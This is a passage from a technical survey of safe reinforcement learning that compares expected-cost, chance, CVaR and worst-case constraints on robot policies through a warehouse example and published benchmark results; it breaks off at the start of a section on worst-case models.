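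They also describe the cumulative constraint as the more lenient of the two, unlike in the last example, because the budgets differ. If the designer reads "99% safe" as 99% of steps, the budget is five unsafe steps per 500-step episode, and a policy can meet it with a violation in every episode. If the budget is 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, the cumulative constraint is stricter than the probability limit.

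Training on the probability directly is harder because each episode gives only one yes-or-no result. Mestres and colleagues report that learning tended to stall with this approach, possibly because the signal is sparse. They instead trained on a smoothed version of the cost, in which the credit for a safe state shrinks as the robot nears the edge of the safe region.

### What a cost on the current state cannot express

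Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the range of constraints expressible through well-designed cost functions is "quite vast". They presented this as a corollary of the reward hypothesis, the idea that a reward function can describe any goal or purpose. The examples from Abel and colleagues show that the hypothesis fails for rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

The claim about constraints is better supported than the hypothesis behind it. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no single reward ranks policies the way a constrained objective does, except in degenerate cases. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) add in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that even a reward based on the whole trajectory cannot express the goal of giving an outcome at least a 50% chance, with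 no preference for a higher chance. A constraint can express this goal because its budget sets the threshold.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that some set of expected-value limits separates the acceptable policies in a finite list from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of acceptable ones. A deterministic policy's occupancy measure is never an average of different ones, so enough limits can always separate deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. However, the proof may use one limit for each unacceptable policy, and a robot with two actions in each of 100 states has about 10³⁰ deterministic policies.

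Another difficulty with rare catastrophes is that a designer may want large total costs to count more than proportionally. Suppose each scrape costs 1, and the designer wants a trip to count as the square of its number of scrapes, so that two scrapes count as 4 and three as 9. The first scrape must then add 1, the second 3 and the third 5, but a cost that depends only on the current state and action must be the same for all three.

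Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for returns. If two rewards put all trajectories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So changing the reward can't turn a return into its logarithm, or apply any of the other standard formulas economists use for risk aversion. Those formulas can rank a policy that reliably earns 5 above one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second has the higher average. They explain that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the robot has already earned, which the current state doesn't record.

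This theorem is about ranking every trajectory. A constraint only has to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, but it has the same weakness, as a small example shows. Suppose a robot carries fragile cargo down two ramps on each trip. Braking hard on one ramp is harmless, but braking hard on both cracks the cargo, and nobody finds out until the customer unpacks it. Policy X tosses a coin at the start of each trip to choose which ramp to brake hard on. Policy Y tosses a coin to choose whether to brake hard on both ramps or on neither.

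Under both policies, the robot brakes hard on each ramp on half of its trips. Any cost that depends only on the ramp and the action therefore has the same expected total for both, so both policies meet a given limit or both exceed it. Yet policy Y cracks the cargo on half of all trips, while policy X never does.

### What memory recovers

The cargo problem can be solved by adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has already braked hard on this trip. The designer can then assign a cost of 1 to braking hard again, which makes the expected cost equal to the probability of cracked cargo. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe the limits that Abel and colleagues found as limits on rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space, so enlarging the state can remove these limits.

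The same approach works for any function f of a trip's total cost, with f(0) = 0. Let the state include the running total z, and replace each cost c with

$$f(z + c) - f(z)$$

These charges add up to f of the final total. If f is the square, the charges for the scrapes are 1, 3 and 5, as before. If f jumps from 0 to 1 at a total of 1,000, the expected charge for a trip is the probability that its total reaches 1,000. A fixed f is not enough for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst x% of trips, because the cutoff for the worst x% depends on the policy.

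Skalse and Abate mention a closely related exception to their theorem. If the environment is a tree, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the whole history and a suitable reward can transform the return in any way. They object that building such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not carry over to another one. That objection is fair for trees, but a robot can keep a running total in any environment by adding up its costs. This does make the problem larger, since tracking whole-number totals from 0 to 1,000 multiplies the number of states by 1,001.

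A reward machine is a more compact form of memory. It is always in one of a finite number of modes, changes mode when specified events happen, and gives rewards that depend on the change of mode. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, in all 289 ordered pairs, by which policy rankings each can express. Reward machines can express every ranking that ordinary rewards can, and some others.

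Reward machines still fail on requirements that apply forever. Suppose a robot runs indefinitely. If its chance of falling at each step is zero, it never falls, but if the chance is one in a billion, it is certain to fall eventually. The expected discounted cost of falling is almost the same in both cases, and Subramani and colleagues prove that a tiny change in the policy can never make a reward machine's score jump. A temporal-logic formula can distinguish the two cases. The paper's comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the current state, and it doesn't consider how hard each kind of objective is to train on.

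Some requirements, such as a limit on the variance of the total cost, can't be expressed as expected-cost limits even if the cost can depend on the complete record of the trip. If two policies meet an expected-cost limit, so does a third that picks one of them by coin toss before each trip, because its expected cost is the average of theirs. Suppose the first policy has a total cost of 0 on every trip and the second has a total cost of 100 on every trip. Both have zero variance, but the third has a variance of 2,500. A variance limit below 2,500 would therefore accept the first two and reject the third, which no set of expected-cost limits can do.

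Skalse and Abate identify another gap in requirements about what could happen, such as never entering a state from which the robot could quickly reach an unsafe one. In a known environment, the designer can list those states and penalize the robot for entering them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses such a requirement in every environment, unless the requirement doesn't really depend on the environment. This matters for robots trained in simulation, because a list made for the simulator may be wrong for the real building.

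### Which constraints convert into which

Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms of constraint by whether one can replace another. One form converts into another if the second can always be set up to accept exactly the same policies. One form conservatively approximates another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

| Constraint | What it limits | Relation to other forms |
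|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Average total cost | Converts into expected cost per step |
| Expected unsafe visits | Average number of unsafe states | Special case of expected total |
| Expected cost per step | Average cost at each step, with a limit for each | Most general of the forms based on averages |
| Joint chance constraint | Probability of any unsafe state | Undiscounted expected unsafe visits approximate it conservatively |
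| Almost-sure total | Total cost, with probability one | Converts into almost-sure cost per step with varying limits |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | Cost at every step, with probability one | Special case of the form with varying limits |
| Almost-sure cost per step, varying limits | The same, with a limit for each step | Most general of the almost-sure forms |

The conversions from a limit on total cost to a limit on each step track the remaining budget. If a robot has a budget of 25 and has spent 10, the next step may cost at most 15, and the total stays within 25 exactly when every step obeys this rule. With discounting, the remainder is also divided by γ at each step. Because each step's limit depends on the cost already incurred on that trip, the robot's state must include the remaining budget.

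For averages, the conversion doesn't let a designer work out step limits before training and use them in place of the total, because the step limits in the proof depend on the policy under test. Suppose trips have two steps and the expected total may be at most 1. A policy that costs 1 and then 0 meets this limit, as does one that costs 0 and then 1. Step limits fixed in advance would have to be at least 1 at both steps for both policies to pass, but then a policy that costs 1 at each step would also pass, even though its total is 2.

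None of the theorems connects limits on average cost with almost-sure limits, but part of the connection is easy to prove. If the total cost never exceeds 25, its average cannot exceed 25. The converse holds when the budget is zero, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are zero with probability one. An expected-cost limit of zero can therefore forbid a catastrophe completely, but then no policy can keep its expected cost strictly below the limit. This violates Slater's condition, which the proof that constrained problems have no duality gap requires.

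## Do limits on tail risk or failure probability catch the rare catastrophe?

An expected-cost limit cannot distinguish warehouse policies A, B and C, because all three have an average cost of 10. A designer can instead limit either how often trips go over budget or the average cost of the worst trips. Both limits apply to the tail, meaning the highest trip costs.

### Counting overruns and averaging the worst trips

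A chance constraint limits the probability that a trip is unsafe. If X is the total cost of a trip and d is the budget, it requires

$$P(X > d) \le \delta$$

Suppose d = 25 and δ = 5%. Policy A never exceeds the budget, so it passes. Policy B scrapes shelves on 10% of trips, so it fails. Policy C hits a person on 1% of trips, so it passes. The constraint limits only how often overruns happen, so C would still pass if each accident had a cost of one million. Mestres and colleagues also set a chance constraint for their humanoid.

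Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take size into account. At level α, it is the average cost of the worst fraction α of trips. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that it is also the solution of a small minimisation problem, which Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, write as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,X-\eta)\big]\Big\}$$

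Here η is a trial cutoff. The formula averages the amount by which trips exceed the cutoff, divides by α and adds the cutoff back. The minimum occurs where η separates the worst fraction α of trips from the rest. For policy C at α = 0.1, the average excess over a cutoff between 0 and 1,000 is 0.01 × (1,000 − η), so the expression in braces equals 100 + 0.9η. This is smallest at η = 0, which gives a CVaR of 100.

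For any fixed η, the expression is an ordinary expected cost, provided the robot's state includes the running total of cost. A policy meets a CVaR limit of d if at least one η makes the expression at most d. An algorithm can therefore search over η and policies together, even though the right cutoff depends on the policy.

| Policy | Average cost | Trips over 25 | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.05 | CVaR at 0.01 |
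|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B (scraped shelves) | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C (a person is hit) | 10 | 1% | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

A CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 rejects both B and C, but the two policies have the same CVaR. The worst 10% of C's trips include nine harmless trips for every accident, which lower the average. The two CVaRs differ only when α is below 0.1, and C's reflects the full cost of an accident only once α falls to 0.01. The choice of α therefore determines how rare an accident can be before CVaR understates its cost. At α = 0.01, for example, a policy with an accident costing 10,000 on 0.1% of trips would have the same CVaR as C.

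If a policy does harm on no more than a fraction α of its trips, the worst fraction α contains all of the harm, and CVaR is the average cost divided by α. For such a policy, a limit of 25 on CVaR at 0.1 is the same as an expected-cost limit of 2.5. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) gives the general result that an average cost of at most d guarantees only that CVaR is at most d/α. A designer can therefore enforce any tail limit with a strict enough limit on average cost, but this also rejects policies with small, frequent costs. Policy A, for example, has a CVaR of 10, which is within the limit of 25, but would fail the expected-cost limit of 2.5.

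A CVaR limit is always at least as strict as the matching chance constraint, as Tangri and Calliess note. If more than 5% of trips cost over 25, then the worst 5% all do, and their average must exceed 25 too. Tangri and Calliess propose a third limit that is stricter still. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution of cost with mean μ (below d) and variance σ²:

$$P(X > d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2}$$

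The Canary method requires the right-hand side to be at most δ. Variance depends on squared costs, so large harms count disproportionately. Policy C has a variance of 9,900, compared with 900 for policy B. With d = 25 and δ = 5%, both policies fail this requirement by a wide margin.

The next table gives the highest accident rate that each limit allows. It covers policies whose only harm is hitting people, and each hit is assigned a cost of 1,000.

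| Limit | Highest accident rate | At 200 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| Over 25 on at most 5% of trips | 1 trip in 20 | 10 a day |
| Average cost at most 25 | 1 trip in 40 | 5 a day |
| CVaR at 0.1 at most 25 | 1 trip in 400 | 1 every 2 days |
| CVaR at 0.01 at most 25 | 1 trip in 4,000 | 1 every 20 days |
| Canary's limit with d = 25, δ = 5% | about 1 trip in 30,000 | 1 every 5 months |

The 5% chance constraint is the weakest of the five limits, weaker even than the limit on average cost. Canary's limit is the strictest, but it rejects some harmless policies. For example, if trip costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, no trip exceeds 25, but the variance of 33 is nearly three times what the limit allows. In three benchmark environments, Canary was the only method that reliably kept the rate of overruns within its limit during training.

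### Why tail limits are harder to train

A trip's average cost is the sum of the average costs of its stages, but its probability of going over budget can't be calculated by adding up a probability for each stage. Suppose a trip has two stages, each costing 20 half of the time and nothing otherwise, with a budget of 25. If both costs always occur on the same trips, half of all trips go over budget. If they never occur together, no trip does. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, prove that the probability cannot be split up by stage, so they evaluate each plan as a whole. They consider plans for tasks such as equipment maintenance and medical treatment. In their experiments, several plans whose average cost was within budget still went over it more than a fifth of the time.

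The direct approach is to run whole trips and record whether each one went over budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives an algorithm that does this. The policy tracks its remaining budget, and a trip counts as a violation if the remainder is negative after a fixed number of steps. Training makes the actions that led to violations less likely. The algorithm then computes an upper confidence bound on the violation probability, accepts the policy only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved".

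This approach has little to learn from when violations are rare. Policy C, for example, has no accidents in 37% of 100-trip batches. Sampled estimates of CVaR have a similar problem, because at α = 0.01 the estimate from 100 trips depends on a single trip. Tangri and Calliess show that both kinds of estimate become unstable as the allowed fraction of violations shrinks.

Most tail methods therefore rely on a critic, a network that predicts the total future cost from a given state and action. A critic learns from every step, before the result of the trip is known. An ordinary critic predicts only the average total cost, while a distributional critic predicts the probability distribution of the total.

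### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, added a distributional critic to soft actor-critic (SAC), a general training method that reuses stored experience. Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, has one network for the mean Q of the future cost and another for its variance V. Each learns from the current step's cost and from the predictions for the next state. If future cost follows a bell curve, its CVaR is

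$$Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{V}$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations at α = 0.1, and plus 2.67 at α = 0.01. The rest works like any Lagrangian method, with this tail estimate in place of the average cost.

Yang and colleagues tested it on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, with a cost limit of 15. They trained each method three times and ran 300 test episodes in total.

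| Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian, which limits average cost, met its limit but had a much worse tail than the unconstrained robot. Nearly all of its cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. WCSAC at α = 0.1 brought the tail within the limit with a modest loss of return (a random policy scores −20.1). WCSAC's tail cost was about ten times its average cost, so the same policy would also have met an expected-cost limit of 1.5. The test was easy because the goal and hazard stayed in the same place in every episode.

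A normal distribution describes rare catastrophes poorly. Policy C has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of about 99.5. From these, the normal formula gives a CVaR of 185 at α = 0.1, but the true value is 100. At α = 0.01 it gives 275, but the true value is 1,000. The formula therefore overestimates the cost of moderately rare events and greatly underestimates the cost of very rare ones.

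Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the bell curve with a generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves that statisticians use for extremes such as floods. Their method, EVO, fits the curve to the costs above the average and then limits a high quantile of the total cost, such as the 0.95 quantile, which 5% of trips exceed. It also replays extreme experiences more often in training. In their data, the new curve followed the tail more closely than a bell curve did. But a fitted curve can only extrapolate from observed costs. If a robot has scraped shelves but never hit anyone, the curve predicts the cost of worse scrapes, not the cost of hitting a person.

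Other successors predict a set of quantiles and assume no particular shape for the distribution. Training the critic to predict the 0.9 quantile penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles where 10% of outcomes lie above it. In practice, the methods use a smoothed version of this penalty, then average the highest quantiles to estimate CVaR. Keswani and colleagues use this kind of critic in SL-SAC but set the multiplier from the CVaR of recent real episodes, because a critic that underestimates the tail early in training would keep the penalty too small. They also prove that the error in the CVaR estimate can reach the critic's typical quantile error divided by √α, which is about three times that error at α = 0.1 and ten times at 0.01.

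SL-SAC had the lowest cost on seven of ten benchmark tasks, but the main results give average costs, so they don't show whether the method controls tail risk. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1 collisions or road departures per episode, every method tested stayed above the limit.

All critics of this kind predict the cost still to come, while the designer cares about the total for the trip. They also usually discount later costs, which gives late harm too little weight.

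### When the safe route is hard to find

A tail limit can also stop a robot from discovering the behaviour that would satisfy the limit. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small maze. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which the robot cannot see in advance. The long route always has a cost of 4, which is within the limit of 5.

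If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short route costs 4.7 on average and passes an expected-cost limit. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so only the long route passes the tail limit. Over ten training runs each, SAC-Lagrangian always took the short route, while WCSAC found the long route six times. When the guard appeared 10% of the time, WCSAC found the long route in only three runs, and the robots that failed tended to take neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the failures to cautious exploration, in which the critic overestimated the cost of the long route and the robot rarely tried it.

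Their own method, ORAC, trains several critics and explores optimistically. While gathering experience, it uses a reward estimate near the top of the plausible range and a tail-cost estimate near the bottom. It found the long route in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. This exploration increases risk during training, and McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration.

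### How bad are the worst episodes of standard algorithms?

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the tails of the cost distributions for five standard algorithms that limit expected cost. They used three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with the same 1,000-step episodes and cost budget of 25 as in Safety Gym. The point robot drives to goals in PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, and presses buttons in PointButton1.

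After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 episodes. They estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 as the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes, and judged a policy safe in the tail if that estimate was at most 25. They tested all five algorithms, the fifth being FOCOPS, a later relative of CPO, on PointGoal1, and two of the five on each of the other tasks.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
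|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
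| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The average is most clearly misleading for CPO on PointGoal1, where the average cost of 19 is within budget but the worst tenth of episodes average 139 and account for almost three-quarters of the total cost.

CPO's result is also the only one in the table that fits the paper's title. In the other eight rows, the average cost is two to three and a half times the budget, so checking the average would have caught the problem. These rows are evidence that the algorithms failed to meet their cost limit, but they provide little evidence about whether meeting it would have been enough.

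### Tightening the constraint on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

| Kind of constraint | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | The robot pursues reward only in states from which a critic predicts it can stay safe | 13 |
| Budget as state | The policy sees how much budget remains, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget runs out | 4 |
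| Tail-driven multiplier | The multiplier follows the tail cost of the last ten training episodes | 12 |
| Quantile critic | The critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and the policy's penalty depends on the highest | 9 |

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 still had an average cost above about 130, often higher than before the penalty grew. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every setting and the tail cost was between 200 and 420. The only multiplier-based settings that kept a high return had a multiplier close to zero, and their average costs were far over budget.

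A robot that does almost nothing can still have such high-cost episodes, probably because it keeps incurring cost when it stops or lingers inside a hazard. Consistent with this, Tetteh and Fleming found that the costliest navigation episodes accumulated their cost over long stretches. They suggest that hazards may lie where the task requires the robot to go, so that penalizing cost also discourages the task.

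Each of the 38 runs used a different configuration with a single random seed, so no configuration was repeated. The tail-driven multiplier was also a weak version of the idea, because some of its runs estimated CVaR at 0.1 from only ten episodes, which makes the estimate just the cost of the worst episode.

### Why the running robots did better

The results for running robots were very different. In these tasks, the robot receives a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming compared SAC-Lagrangian with OQ-SAC, their adaptation of ORAC, which combines optimistic exploration with a quantile critic and a fixed multiplier for each task.

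| Robot | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC kept the tail cost at or below 25 in every training run on three robots, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian all exceeded 25 in every run. Two of the results on one of those tasks, PointPush1, are further examples of a misleading average. OQ-SAC had an average cost of 20 but a tail cost of 204, and SAC-Lagrangian had an average of 8 but a tail of 76. The robot earned no reward under either method.

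The success with running robots did not depend on measuring the tail. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's tail penalty with one on the average cost, HalfCheetah and Hopper remained safe in the tail, and Hopper's return rose from 877 to 1,246. Training the ordinary algorithms with a lower target for average cost also worked in three of four cases, though each was run with only one seed. SAC-Lagrangian was safe in the tail on HalfCheetah with a target of 10 and on Hopper with a target of 5. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on Hopper with a target of 5, but not on HalfCheetah with any target they tried. An average of 2.5 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1, so the targets that worked were looser than that guarantee requires.

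The paper's version of WCSAC, which has a tail measure built in, did worse than this. Its tail was safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but averaged 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. Its return on Ant was −683.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control tail risk when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every test episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of those on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were within budget, and on PointGoal2 the safe episodes earned almost no reward. This makes sense because a running robot can slow down at any point, while a navigating robot faces a new layout each episode and may find hazards in its way.

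They tested the idea by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail cost rose to 397. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern, with a return of −0.4 and a tail cost of 116. The trained robot in that run stayed within budget on 94% of episodes, so it would pass a chance constraint that allows overruns on 10% of them. It would fail a CVaR limit set at the same budget, because the cost in its worst tenth of episodes was more than four times the budget.

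Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their study does not establish the cause. The tail was controllable in every running task and in no navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. The hazard experiment used one seed and found no safe setting. Most other results come from three training runs, and each tail estimate rests on ten episodes. The study could not reliably detect catastrophes much rarer than one in a hundred, because an accident that happens on one trip in 1,000 would appear in fewer than a tenth of such tests.

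### Can other methods control the tail in navigation?

McCarthy and colleagues had more success with navigation, under easier conditions. They shortened the episodes to 400 steps, trained for five million steps and limited the average cost of the worst 50% or 25% of episodes to 10. On PointGoal1, ORAC kept the average cost of the worst 25% to 10.0 with a return of 32.8, while SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 31.0 and a return of 35.1. On PointButton1, ORAC met the limit for the worst 50% but exceeded it for the worst 25%, where the cost averaged 12.7.

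These figures also limit the average for the worst 10% of episodes. If the worst 25% average 10, the worst 10% can average at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming's best ratio on PointGoal1 was 4.4. Their robots trained for only one million steps, so too little training may explain some of the failures they report.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on the same task after ten million training steps. Its method divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. It then measures how far recent costs depart from a reference distribution, which the designer chooses to describe acceptable behaviour, including the acceptable share of overruns. The measure, a kernelized Stein discrepancy, needs only the sampled costs and a formula for the reference, so the method does not have to fit a curve to rare events. If a risk bound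 based on the discrepancy is within its limit, the next update optimizes for reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost.

The table shows the share of episodes within the budget of 25 over the last fifth of training, and the average return of those episodes.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%, return 19.2 | 98.8%, return 3.7 | 98.7%, return 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%, return 22.9 | 99.7%, return 3.2 | 99.8%, return 12.7 |
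| PointCircle1 | 77.5%, return 47.2 | 99.0%, return 44.3 | 99.2%, return 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%, return 18.2 | 99.5%, return 15.6 | 99.7%, return 16.8 |

On the two tasks where the robot drives to goals, SteinGate made overruns rare and kept about half of CPO's return. This is good evidence that a robot can avoid constant violations in navigation and still make progress.

The share of episodes within budget does not show whether the tail is safe in Tetteh and Fleming's sense, because it does not measure the size of the overruns. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes went over budget. If those episodes had an average cost above 192, the average of the worst tenth would exceed 25, even if every other episode had zero cost. Episodes with costs that high are common in Tetteh and Fleming's data.

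Chemingui and colleagues chose to ignore the size of overruns, arguing that whether an episode exceeds the budget matters more than by how much. That is reasonable if the budget marks the point of disaster, but in the warehouse it would make a scraped shelf equivalent to an injured person. Under a reference that tolerates overruns on 5% of trips, policy B's overruns would be excessive and policy C's acceptable, as they were under the 5% chance constraint.

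Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, trained 175 policies, using seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each. Eighteen of these policies met the limit on average cost but exceeded it in the tail. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern. The count is rough because each policy's tail cost comes from only the worst of 20 episodes. The costs were also artificial, combining a small penalty for effort with a spike whenever the overall magnitude of the robot's sensor readings exceeded a fixed threshold.

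BCPPO itself addresses a different danger, situations the robot has rarely met in training. It trains five cost critics on different random selections of the data and penalises actions on which they disagree. When Hou and colleagues removed part of the training data, the critics disagreed more in the missing region. On PointPush1 with the artificial costs, BCPPO's tail averaged 0.20 per step, compared with 1.33 for PPO-Lagrangian, and BCPPO's return was slightly higher.

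Hou and colleagues say that the penalty is not a limit on the tail and provides no guarantee. It depends on disagreement among five critics, which can give similar estimates for a danger that is well understood but random, such as a person who steps out from behind a shelf on 1% of trips. The multiplier for the average cost also scales the penalty, so the penalty disappears whenever that multiplier falls to zero. On the Ant task, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates. BCPPO therefore gives a policy that is comfortably within its average budget no incentive to improve its tail.

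## What does a controller optimised for the worst case do?

Every tail limit has a level, such as α = 0.1 or δ = 5%, and harm much rarer than that level has little effect on whether a policy meets the limit. Worst-case criteria need no such level, but researchers use "worst case" in two senses. Some judge a policy by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and others by its average outcome under the worst model of the world in a stated set, which is a much weaker requirement.

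### The worst possible outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions. He proposed the minimax criterion, which selects the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. For returns, this means

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\tau \text{ possible under } \pi} G(\tau)$$

García and Fernández reproduce his example, in which two policies, π and μ, act in a world with three states.

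| Policy | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

Standard training selects π because its average return is 1 point higher. The minimax criterion selects μ because its worst return is 266 points higher. μ's worst return equals its average, so it earns the same amount every time. Most people would probably prefer μ too, but the minimax criterion depends only on the worst return, so it would select μ even if π averaged a million points.

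A worst-case criterion depends only on which outcomes have a probability above zero, whereas an average weights each outcome by its probability. In the warehouse, policies A, B and C have worst costs of 10, 100 and 1,000. If C hit a person on one trip in a billion instead of one in 100, it would cause one accident about every 13,700 years at 200 trips a day. Its worst cost would still be 1,000, so the criterion would still rank C below B, which scrapes shelves on every tenth trip.

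For the same reason, the criterion does not reward making an accident rarer. If every policy that does the job has some chance of hitting a person, each has a worst-case cost of at least 1,000. The choice between them then depends on other costs, and a policy that hits people often may rank first because its route is shorter.

### Learning from the worst result so far

Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning, keeps an estimate Q̂(s, a) of the worst return that can follow action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it makes the update

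$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The estimate can fall but never rise, so it has to start at or above its true value. Suppose the estimate for an action is 10 and one attempt leads to a result of −1,000. The estimate drops to −1,000 and stays there, even if the next billion attempts go well. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the average, would move only part of the way towards −1,000 and then recover.

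Q̂-learning treats an accident from a given action in a given state as impossible until it happens once, and as certain afterwards. If the action causes an accident once in a billion attempts, a robot that makes 50 decisions a second would have to keep trying it in that state for an average of 231 days before the first accident.

García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and unreliable movement, and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. The agent learned to jump off the cliff from its starting square. If a fall is possible on every route, jumping at once has the best worst case. For example, if each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 100, walking ten steps and then falling gives a total of 110, which is worse than jumping immediately. When Gaskett had the agent choose some actions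 at random during training, it instead learned a path very close to the edge.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Mihatsch and Neuneier called the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". Heger himself proposed a milder version that ignores the lowest returns if their probability is less than α. At α = 5%, it ignores policy C's accidents, as the 5% chance constraint did.

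Gaskett's own compromise, β-pessimistic Q-learning, moves its estimate for an action towards

$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, while setting it to 1 assumes that the robot will always take its worst action next. This pessimism differs from Heger's because the minimum is over the robot's own actions rather than over chance events. At β = 0.5, the agent was as pessimistic as with Q̂-learning, but it sometimes reached the goal.

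*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) interprets the weight β as the probability that a fault or an attacker takes control at the next step. Suppose a robot can pass a drop, where its best next action is worth 10 and its worst is worth −1,000, or take a detour worth 5. Without discounting, β = 0.5 gives the route past the drop a value of −495, so the robot takes the detour. If the chance of losing control is 0.1%, that route is worth about 9 and the robot passes the drop. The detour becomes better when the chance exceeds about 0.5%.

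This method lets a robot prepare for failures that never happen in training, because it computes their effect from its existing estimates. But the designer has to supply the probability of these failures, and the result is again an average.

### The worst model in a set

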